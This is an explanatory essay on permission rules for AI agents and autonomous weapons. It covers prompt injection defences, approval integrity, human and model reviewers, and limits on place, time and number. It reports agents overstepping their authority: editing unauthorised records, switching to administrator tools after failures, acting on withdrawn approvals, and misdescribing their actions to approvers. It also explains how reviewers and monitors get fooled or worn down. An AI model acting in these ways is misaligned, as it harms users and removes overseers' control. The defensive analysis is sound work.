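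1. Equipment on the ground sends the aircraft a challenge that nobody could have predicted.
2. The aircraft's transponder combines the challenge with a secret key and sends back the result.
3. The ground equipment has the same key and makes the same calculation.
4. If the results agree, the equipment marks the aircraft as friendly.

An attacker who records a reply can't reuse it, because the next challenge will be different. If the reply is 20 bits long, a random guess is right only about once in a million attempts.

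A valid reply shows that someone with the key answered, which is strong evidence of a friend as long as only friends have the key. An enemy might capture a transponder with the key still loaded, or pass the challenge to a friendly aircraft and relay its answer. A strict time limit makes the second attack harder, because relaying adds delay.

Sharing one key among many aircraft increases the risk that it will be captured. Suppose 500 aircraft carry the same key, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it on a given day. The chance that at least one loses it that day is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Frequent key changes limit how long a stolen key works, but at each change ground crews might load the wrong key, which would leave a friendly aircraft unable to give a valid reply.

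### Why a missing reply is weak evidence

Any of these could explain why an aircraft does not reply:

- It is hostile and has no key.
- It is a neutral aircraft, such as an airliner, and never had a key.
- It is friendly, but its transponder has failed or has the wrong key.
- It is friendly, but its crew has switched off the transponder to avoid detection.
- Terrain, interference or jamming has blocked the challenge or the reply.

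Bayes' rule shows why replies and silence differ so much as evidence. A valid reply multiplies the odds that an aircraft is friendly rather than hostile by

P(reply | friend) / P(reply | enemy).

The denominator is the enemy's chance of producing a valid reply. Engineers can make it very small with longer replies and better protection of keys, so there is no fixed limit to how strong this evidence can be. Silence multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by

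P(silence | enemy) / P(silence | friend).

Here the numerator can't exceed 1, so the factor is at most 1 / P(silence | friend). That limit rises only if friendly aircraft reply more reliably, so better cryptography can't raise it.

Suppose 5 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to reply and an enemy can fake a reply once in a million attempts. A valid reply then multiplies the odds of a friend by 950,000, while no reply multiplies the odds of an enemy by only about 20. The 2003 Iraq war had an estimated 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, a crew that fired at everything that failed to reply would hit about 200 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile.

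Repeating the query helps when interference is brief, but not when the transponder has no power. A crew can treat a valid reply as a good reason to hold fire, but it needs other evidence before treating a silent aircraft as hostile.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Computer systems also use credentials to decide what a program may do. Many check which user or program made a request and look up its permissions. Others use capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name an object and carry permission to use it in a particular way. A program with a capability to write to a file needs no other permission to write to it.

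Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a problem that capabilities can solve. A compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. Users could choose the file in which the compiler stored debugging information, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

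The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the system checked only the compiler's permission. A program like this, which someone induces to use its real authority for another purpose, is called a confused deputy. The attack requires no forgery. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file. The user had no token for the billing file, so they could not have given the compiler authority to write there. The compiler would still have had its own token for the statistics.

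*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI agent that browses the web "a textbook confused deputy". The agent acts through its user's logged-in accounts while reading pages that strangers wrote.

Capabilities protect an agent only if they are narrow enough. A token to pay anyone up to $100 would not stop the payment to Mallory, but a token for a single payment of $100 to BillPay would. But if the bill itself is fraudulent, the software will correctly verify the narrower token and make the payment.

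The authenticity of a credential and the rightness of the purpose are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | Right purpose | Wrong purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credential | A friendly aircraft replies and lands | The compiler overwrites the billing records |
| No valid credential | The Tornado returns to base without replying | A fraudster's forged email fails authentication |

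### Labelling data by source

A trusted record of origin can help with the question of purpose, because it shows who influenced an action. Email authentication is a simple case, since it links a message to a domain. For AI agents, software can keep a more detailed record, called provenance, of where each piece of data came from and who could have influenced it. Permission based on provenance has three steps:

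1. The software labels each value with its source, such as the user, a bill or an incoming message.
2. It carries the labels through the agent's work. A value that the agent derives from several others gets all of their labels.
3. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software checks whether the sources of each argument may set that argument.

Let L(v) be the set of sources that could have influenced a value v. If the agent computes v from a and b, then L(v) = L(a) ∪ L(b). For each argument i, the rule's author chooses a set of acceptable sources, Aᵢ. The call may go ahead only if L(vᵢ) ⊆ Aᵢ for every argument, where vᵢ is the value of argument i. In the bill-payment example, the rule accepts the bill the user named as a source for the recipient. "BillPay" passes because it came from that bill, and "Mallory" fails because it came from a message.

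The second step is difficult with a language model because each word it writes may draw on anything it has read. A fully cautious label on its output would therefore list every source in the conversation, and an agent that had read a message from a stranger could no longer pay anyone. The systems CaMeL, ToolFence and PACE try to avoid this.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task. The other extracts information from untrusted material but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each value and checks each tool call. Text in a bill, for example, can change a value such as the recipient's name, but it can't add a step to the program.

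ToolFence leaves the ordinary agent unchanged but checks its actions before they run. A separate model first writes a contract for the task. This model receives the user's request and an approved description of the tools, but no untrusted content. For each sensitive argument in a tool call, the contract either fixes the exact value or names the tool output in which the value must appear. It also limits how many times the call may run. Ordinary software checks each call against the contract. If the agent needs a step that the contract omits, a reviewing model can add it.

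*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from ToolFence's, also checks each call just before it runs. It records how data has moved between sources, tools and files, and matches the arguments of each new call to values in this record. It looks for a recorded path from an untrusted or secret source to a harmful effect, and separately checks whether the user's request authorises that effect.

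### How well the three systems work

Both teams compared their systems with CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, in which attackers have planted instructions in the data. The table gives results for one model from each team.

| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence team, Qwen3-Max | None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 6.3 seconds |
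| | CaMeL | 0% | 43.1% | 81.7 seconds |
| | ToolFence | 0% | 64.3% | 10.3 seconds |
| PACE team, GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 100% | 73.8% | Not reported |
| | CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% | Not reported |
| | PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% | Not reported |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable because ToolFence averages six styles of attack, while PACE reports the most successful of three. Their results for CaMeL also conflict. No attack succeeded against it in ToolFence's tests on four models, but more than a third did in PACE's test on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each team was running a competitor's system, so these results are weak evidence of how secure CaMeL is when its own developers set it up.

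The teams agree that CaMeL completed many fewer tasks. In the ToolFence team's timing test, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as the undefended agent, which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated code generation. ToolFence took about 1.6 times as long as the undefended agent. The PACE paper gives no figure for PACE's added delay.

ToolFence did much worse against the refined attacks, which were spread over several records. These attacks succeeded against Qwen3-Max 76 per cent of the time when it was undefended, 35 per cent with CaMeL and 29 per cent with ToolFence. The attackers could make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the reviewing model might then add it to the contract.

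The PACE team also tested an automated attacker that rewrote its instructions after each failure, with up to 50 attempts at each of 30 goals. It achieved 21 goals against the undefended agent and none against PACE. With only 30 goals, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11 per cent. The team chose only goals outside the authority PACE had derived from the user's request. In an audit of 629 combinations of user tasks and attacks, 254 of the attackers' intended calls passed the basic authority check, so other safeguards would have to stop them.

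PACE's mathematical guarantees cover only a strict version of the system. The team tested a more permissive version, in which a call blocked by the path check can still go through if the authority check approves it.

### When labels are too coarse

A rule that blocks everything untrusted data might have influenced is secure but often useless. PACE tested its components separately on Qwen 3.8 27B. In AgentDojo, the path check alone reduced successful attacks from 37 per cent to zero, but task completion fell from 77 to 14 per cent. The authority check alone also stopped every attack, and task completion fell only to 65 per cent.

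On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents have to adapt their plans as they work, agents completed no tasks with the path check alone. Even the complete system cut completion from 67 to 33 per cent on the cases in this comparison. On the full benchmark it cut completion by only about three percentage points, so the drop depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

Useful work often requires an agent to act on information from strangers. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails the user a code and tells the agent to enter it on another page. Both come from outside, but the agent has to use them to do what the user asked. When the ToolFence team stopped the reviewing model from adding steps during a task, completion under attack fell from 44 to 36 per cent, below the undefended agent's 40 per cent.

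Labels can miss influence as well as exaggerate it. PACE can recognise a secret after some standard changes of format, but not after the agent paraphrases or translates it. Tracking a call's arguments also doesn't show who prompted the call. An attacker might persuade an agent to pay a genuine bill twice, with the correct recipient and amount both times. ToolFence prevents this by limiting the number of payments. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) separates the call from its arguments more generally, and requires authority for the decision to call a tool as well as for the values in the call.

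### Making sure that the approved action is the one that runs

A person's approval is another credential, and it can be genuine even when the person has misunderstood the action. Coding agents often write the summaries that people read before approving a command. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that a compromised agent can describe something harmless and run something else. Weng calls the property that would prevent this "consent integrity".

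Irshad and colleagues' browser agent takes the recipient, amount and other details directly from the action it is about to perform. It displays them in a part of the browser that web pages can't change, and checks just before execution that the action has not changed. In tests of 24 scenarios with five models, between 68 and 100 per cent of attacks succeeded without this system and none succeeded with it. The agents completed 78 per cent of the legitimate tasks.

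European payment rules require the code that confirms an online payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, and to stop working if either changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents' tool calls. Trusted software displays the exact call, the user's phone signs a fingerprint of it with a secret key, and the software runs only that call.

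They tested the display with an agent that had to email a report to the user's boss. The compromised agent added an outsider as a hidden recipient and left this out of its description. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the agent's description, but all refused when they saw details taken from the call itself. Across the wider set of tests, the better display raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30 to 98 per cent. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Neither this study nor Irshad and colleagues' used people as approvers, so the results don't show how often a tired employee would notice the extra address.

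Circumstances can also change after someone approves an action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 flaws that developers had already fixed in three agent products. In 12 cases, the software ran something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval still applied after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting the approved script. The earlier `npm test` example, where the command became destructive after a colleague edited the tests, is of this second kind.

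Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which requires the service that makes a change to check, in the same indivisible step, that a current approval covers that exact change and that the facts behind the approval still hold. All the evidence must belong to one approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a document. A colleague then creates version 8, and the manager approves the change for that version too but later withdraws that approval. The first approval is still live and version 8 is current, so a system that checked these facts separately would allow the change. The service should refuse it because no live approval covers version 8.

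Asking the agent to keep track of whether its approval still holds is much less reliable. In one experiment, the instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The owner then withdrew the approval or changed a relevant condition without notifying the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When the agents were notified, those counts fell to one and zero, respectively. A service that checked the approval and its conditions at the moment of the change made no unauthorised changes, with or without a notice, because its design ruled them out. The check added an average of less than a millisecond to actions that took about 50 milliseconds.

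Even an identical call can have a different effect from the one a person approved. Suppose a user approves an email to a mailing list, but someone adds an outsider to the list before the agent sends the email. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and proposes a trial run to find out what a risky call would do. A commit-time check would help only if its author had included the list's membership among the facts to check.

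An approval request can also cover too little to reveal the harm. An agent might first copy a confidential file to a shared folder and later ask permission to make the folder public. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the combined effect of the new action and the earlier ones, next to the user's original restriction. This gives the person more to read, and people who receive too many requests may stop reading them. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, flooding the approver with requests led to a harmful action being approved 45 to 60 per cent of the time, even with their full system.

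### When a trusted source is deceived

Accurate labels and careful checks at execution do not help if the trusted source is wrong. In one ToolFence test, the complete set of checks let through five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the number met the contract's requirement that it come from the user. Li and colleagues consider this a basic limitation of checking where values come from.

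Tracing an action back to the user's request can still settle many cases. *Same Action, Different Justification* tested defences on pairs of irreversible actions with the same tool, target and parameters, only one of which the user had requested. Keyword filters could not distinguish the two actions, but checking a record of the user's requests could. A payment to the false landlord would also pass this check, because the user did request it.

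Deception can also affect an agent's judgement without changing its tool calls. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats the integrity of judgement as a separate requirement from the integrity of instructions and data. An agent reviewing a scientific paper has to read it, and hidden text in the paper might lead the agent to give a higher score. The agent would still use the right tool to send its review to the right editor.

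Detecting that a source has been deceived requires evidence that the deceiver could not also have influenced. Kodathala and colleagues describe two agents that rightly distrusted a suspicious email, but then tried to verify the owner's chat account by messaging that same account, which might have been compromised. A tenant who receives new bank details by email could make the same mistake by replying to the email to confirm them. Calling the landlord on the number in the tenancy agreement would be a better check, because someone who had only broken into the landlord's email could not have changed the tenant's copy of the agreement.

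## Limiting the harm when a signature is wrong

Even a signature that is hard to fake will sometimes match the wrong case. A tenant may ask an agent to pay a fraudster, or an army may capture an enemy radar and switch it on. Anyone who writes a permission rule should assume it will wrongly permit some actions, and decide in advance what other constraints are needed to keep the damage tolerable.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

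The harm to expect from a rule is

expected harm = N × p × h,

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt ends in a wrongful permit, and h is the average harm of a wrongful permit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agent makes 1,000 payments a month and 1 per cent of them are wrong. Of those ten, nine lose $100 each and one loses $9,100, so the average loss per wrong payment, h, is $1,000 and the expected loss is $10,000 a month. A signature that halves the error rate reduces the expected loss to $5,000. If the company keeps the old signature but adds software that refuses every payment above $500, the expected loss falls to $900 because the software stops the $9,100 mistake, but it also refuses every genuine bill above that limit.

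The difference is greater when a fraudster is involved. Suppose the account holds $50,000 and the fraudster has found a kind of false invoice that the rule lets through. The company measured its halved error rate on ordinary payments, so the better signature gives no protection here, and a single payment can empty the account. With the $500 limit, the fraudster needs 100 payments, which an agent could make in minutes. If the company also limits total payments to new recipients to $1,000 a day, and someone notices the fraud within three days, the fraudster can take at most $3,000 through new accounts.

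An adversary chooses the case, which pushes p towards 1 and h towards the largest harm the rule allows. The figure to control is then the greatest harm from one action multiplied by the number of actions possible before someone intervenes. Average harm is still the right measure for accidents, but a weapon or agent that faces opponents also needs a tolerable maximum. For this reason, the ICRC wants commanders to consider every possible strike, not just the likely ones.

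### Place

The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the area in which an autonomous weapon operates, how long it operates and how many strikes it can make. Limiting both area and time reduces the risk of a mistaken strike more than limiting either alone. In the earlier example, a harmless emitter that matched the signature switched on once every 20 hours on average, so a nine-hour search had a 36 per cent chance of meeting one. If such emitters are equally common everywhere, halving the area reduces the chance to 20 per cent, and halving the search time as well reduces it to 11 per cent.

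The equivalent for an AI agent is a sandbox, which might contain a copy of a project and have no internet connection. An agent there can ruin the copy but cannot send it to anyone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. *The Agent Access Model*, a Cloudflare design by Silverlock, recommends controlling network connections as well as tool calls, so a request that gets past one check because of a bug should still meet the other.

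Confining an agent's unreviewed actions to one area protects only what lies outside that area. Claude Code lets its agent edit files in the project folder without review, partly because programmers can usually restore an earlier version. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code in folders that also contained live records of computing jobs and stored data. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the records directly. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were such edits, and 51 of those affected things the user had not authorised the agent to touch. The reviewing model examined none of these edits.

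### Time and number

A time limit helps because the intended set can shrink after someone activates a rule. A 1907 treaty required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The ICRC wants something similar for autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise and switch off in time. It says these weapons should destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose.

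Silverlock proposes giving agents credentials that expire with the task, often within minutes. Companies commonly give software long-lived keys, which a thief can still use months after the work is finished. Silverlock would also tie each credential to a second key that the model never receives, so a stolen credential is useless by itself. Expiry does little to limit harm during the task, though, since an agent can copy a database table and send it elsewhere in seconds.

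Limiting how much an agent may do limits the total harm it can cause. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts from its ban some weapons that contain fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to find and attack a single object and able to destroy and deactivate itself. A company can likewise limit an agent's calls, deletions or spending. The limit has to cover everything that one adversary could exploit. If 50 agents may each spend $500 a day, a trick that works on all of them can cost the company $25,000 a day.

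### Reversibility and the kind of object

People can abort a missile only before impact, but they can often undo what an agent has done. A programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup. A bank can hold a payment for a day before releasing it, which delays the payment but lets the bank cancel it during that day. However, once a stranger has read a leaked document, nobody can undo the leak.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, built reversibility into a measure of how much unneeded authority a defence leaves open. They offer the defence tool calls that a task does not require and give each one a weight:

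| Unneeded call | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reversible read or draft that affects only the user | 1 |
| Reversible action that affects someone else | 3 |
| Irreversible action that affects only the user | 9 |
| Irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money | 27 |

The score is the weight of the calls that the defence allows, divided by the weight of all the calls offered. A defence that blocks 27 unneeded reads but allows one unneeded payment is right 27 times out of 28. It still scores 27/54, because the payment weighs as much as all the reads together, so half of the weighted harm remains possible. The weights are a matter of judgement, and a hospital might give some reads a much higher weight.

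A rule can also exclude whole kinds of object. Besides restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, the ICRC wants to ban those that target people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds and a general profile is unlikely to reflect the change. *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (Moyes, 2019) proposes prohibiting some kinds of system and placing obligations on the users of the rest. Similarly, Claude Code's reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. To carry them out, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

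### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the authority its task needs. It limits the harm from errors nobody foresaw. For example, an agent without a payment tool cannot pay a fraudster, whatever mistake it makes.

Agents do not reliably apply this principle. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for this tendency in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could do the job, three of which had more authority than it required. The narrower tools failed on first use with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and worked on the second try. The researchers counted how often a model used a broader tool within five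 turns without having tried all three narrower ones.

Six of the 11 models chose a broader tool in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one narrower tool and in 35 after trying two. In one case, a smaller Qwen model had to enrol a student in a course. The enrolment service was briefly unavailable and returned an instruction to retry, but the model switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment checks.

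The results show that an agent may use extra authority simply because something went wrong, although a person might also use a stronger tool after two others had failed, and real tools are not always interchangeable. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not fix this. It cut one model's harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent on a separate test, but the model's use of broader tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed directly at the problem reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 per cent, which is still too high for the training to be a reliable safeguard, so it is safer not to give the agent the broader tool.

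Someone has to decide which permissions each task needs. Silverlock suggests writing a template for each kind of task and revising it from records of past runs. A person should decide whether to remove unused permissions, because some may be needed for a rare recovery. Repeated refusals are not good evidence for adding a permission, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

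Tighter permissions do not always make an agent less useful. Sharma and colleagues found that agents completed 37 percentage points more of their ordinary tasks under one defence than under another, even though the first left slightly less authority open.

### Asking a person

Human approval adds protection only if the person has information that the rule lacks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the computer's symbol for an anti-radiation missile, so they based their decision on the computer's mistake. An employee who sees only the command that the software has already checked is in much the same position. Showing the employee who owns the files that the command will delete would help more.

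The person also has to pay attention. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

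Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was promoting auto mode. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But their stakes were equally low throughout a session, so low stakes don't easily explain the decline during it.

These figures suggest that asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose one of an agent's 100 actions is dangerous. If the software asks about all 100, a tired person might catch the dangerous one 5 per cent of the time. If it asks about only the ten most suspicious, a fresh person might catch the dangerous one 17 per cent of the time, provided it is among the ten. Asking about ten is therefore safer if the software includes the dangerous action among them more than about 30 per cent of the time.

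Similar habits may develop over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers had each done at least ten. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

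People often do not notice when their own oversight lapses, according to a small preliminary study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), so a company cannot rely on reviewers to report that they are tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting test cases among the real requests and giving reviewers a break, other work or more training when they miss one. It also recommends choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites researchers at Google DeepMind who expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

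### Automated reviewers and unstated limits

Software companies increasingly use models to do this reviewing. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan by November 2026. According to Anthropic's account of how it built the reviewer, the reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

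Independent researchers have found that reviewers approve unauthorised actions at much higher rates in harder tests. In Ji and colleagues' test, the reviewer approved 70 per cent of the unauthorised actions it examined. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test that used the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers in these three tools approved between 54 and 93 per cent of unauthorised actions.

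The tasks were deliberately vague. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the researchers' answer key permits only the user's own. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the limit that the action broke. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits, such as the owner and project, and submitted the same actions again:

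| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved, before | After | Authorised actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell because the reviewers now had a description of the intended set. Using stronger reviewing models had not helped as much. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. However, the researchers took these limits from the answer key, whereas real users would have to write their own.

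Stating the limits did not remove every error. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as medium risk with little authorisation, and approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. Reversibility makes a mistake less worrying, but an agent still needs permission to delete a colleague's files.

### Withdrawing permission and giving it back

A rule can also withdraw permission when conditions change. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that an autonomous weapon should lose permissions at once when its evidence deteriorates, but regain them slowly. Suppose jamming cuts off a loitering munition's radio link and satellite navigation, so its software stops it from attacking. If one good position reading is enough to restore permission, an enemy could influence when the weapon may fire by briefly pausing the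 jamming.

Even without such a plan, a single reading is weak evidence. If a faulty sensor produces one reading a second and 5 per cent of them look normal by chance, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will look normal within a minute. Ten normal readings in a row would almost never occur by chance, but an enemy who controls the readings could supply them. Oktenli therefore suggests also requiring evidence from an independent source or new input from an operator, depending on the mission.

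One objection is that an enemy could protect everything in the area by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies that the weapon could still navigate, observe and return, and that letting it attack on bad evidence would not defeat the jamming. Those remaining abilities reduce the loss, but the enemy's radar still survives. The Harpy already has a similar drawback, because it breaks off its attack when a radar goes silent.

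Silverlock's design for agents is stricter, because lost permissions never return during a task. For example, an agent that reads protected data may lose access to all outside addresses, and the software withholds the data until every checkpoint has applied this limit. An agent comparing a company's accounts could then not contact a supplier about a discrepancy unless someone authorised a new task. This is usually a modest inconvenience in an office, but a weapon already in the air cannot start again so easily, which is a reason to let it recover some permissions.

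### Testing by people who try to break the rule

Adversarial testers try to cause false matches. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find ones that Claude Code's reviewer would miss. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

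The unseen attacks matter because a developer can easily block known examples without fixing the underlying weakness. The new misses are a reason to repeat old tests after every change. Testers should attack the limits as well as the signature. Oktenli recommends recording a weapon's permissions throughout a simulated attack to see whether short bursts of interference can restore them too early. A company could similarly assume that an attacker already controls its agent and have testers measure how much money they can move before something stops them.

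### What the limits cost, and how they can fail

Every limit stops some useful actions. A small search area may exclude the radar an air force most wants to hit, and a spending cap delays payment of a large bill until someone approves it. People who find limits inconvenient may remove them, as many users have done by approving whole programs in advance. Limits can also encourage people to use agents more. If a safeguard halves the chance of a wrongful permit but a company then gives its agents twice as much work, the expected harm stays the same.

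Many limits also depend on observations that an adversary may be able to influence:

| Limit | What the machine may check | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A satellite position | Transmit false satellite signals |
| Time | A clock | Change the clock |
| Number | A count of actions | Spread the actions over several agents or accounts |
| Reversibility | A record that a backup exists | Damage the backup first |
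| Kind of object | A label such as "test database" | Put the label on a real database |

The ICRC gives false GPS signals as an example of an enemy countermeasure against guided weapons. If false signals shift a weapon's estimated position by 10 km, the weapon may search a town that its operators excluded while its software still calculates that it is inside the permitted area.

Some limits do not depend on such observations. A drone cannot fly further than its fuel allows, and an agent cannot spend more than $500 from an account that holds $500. These limits are harder to defeat, but also harder to relax when there is a good reason. The drone may run out of fuel before it reaches a real target, and the agent cannot pay a genuine bill for $600 until someone adds money to the account.
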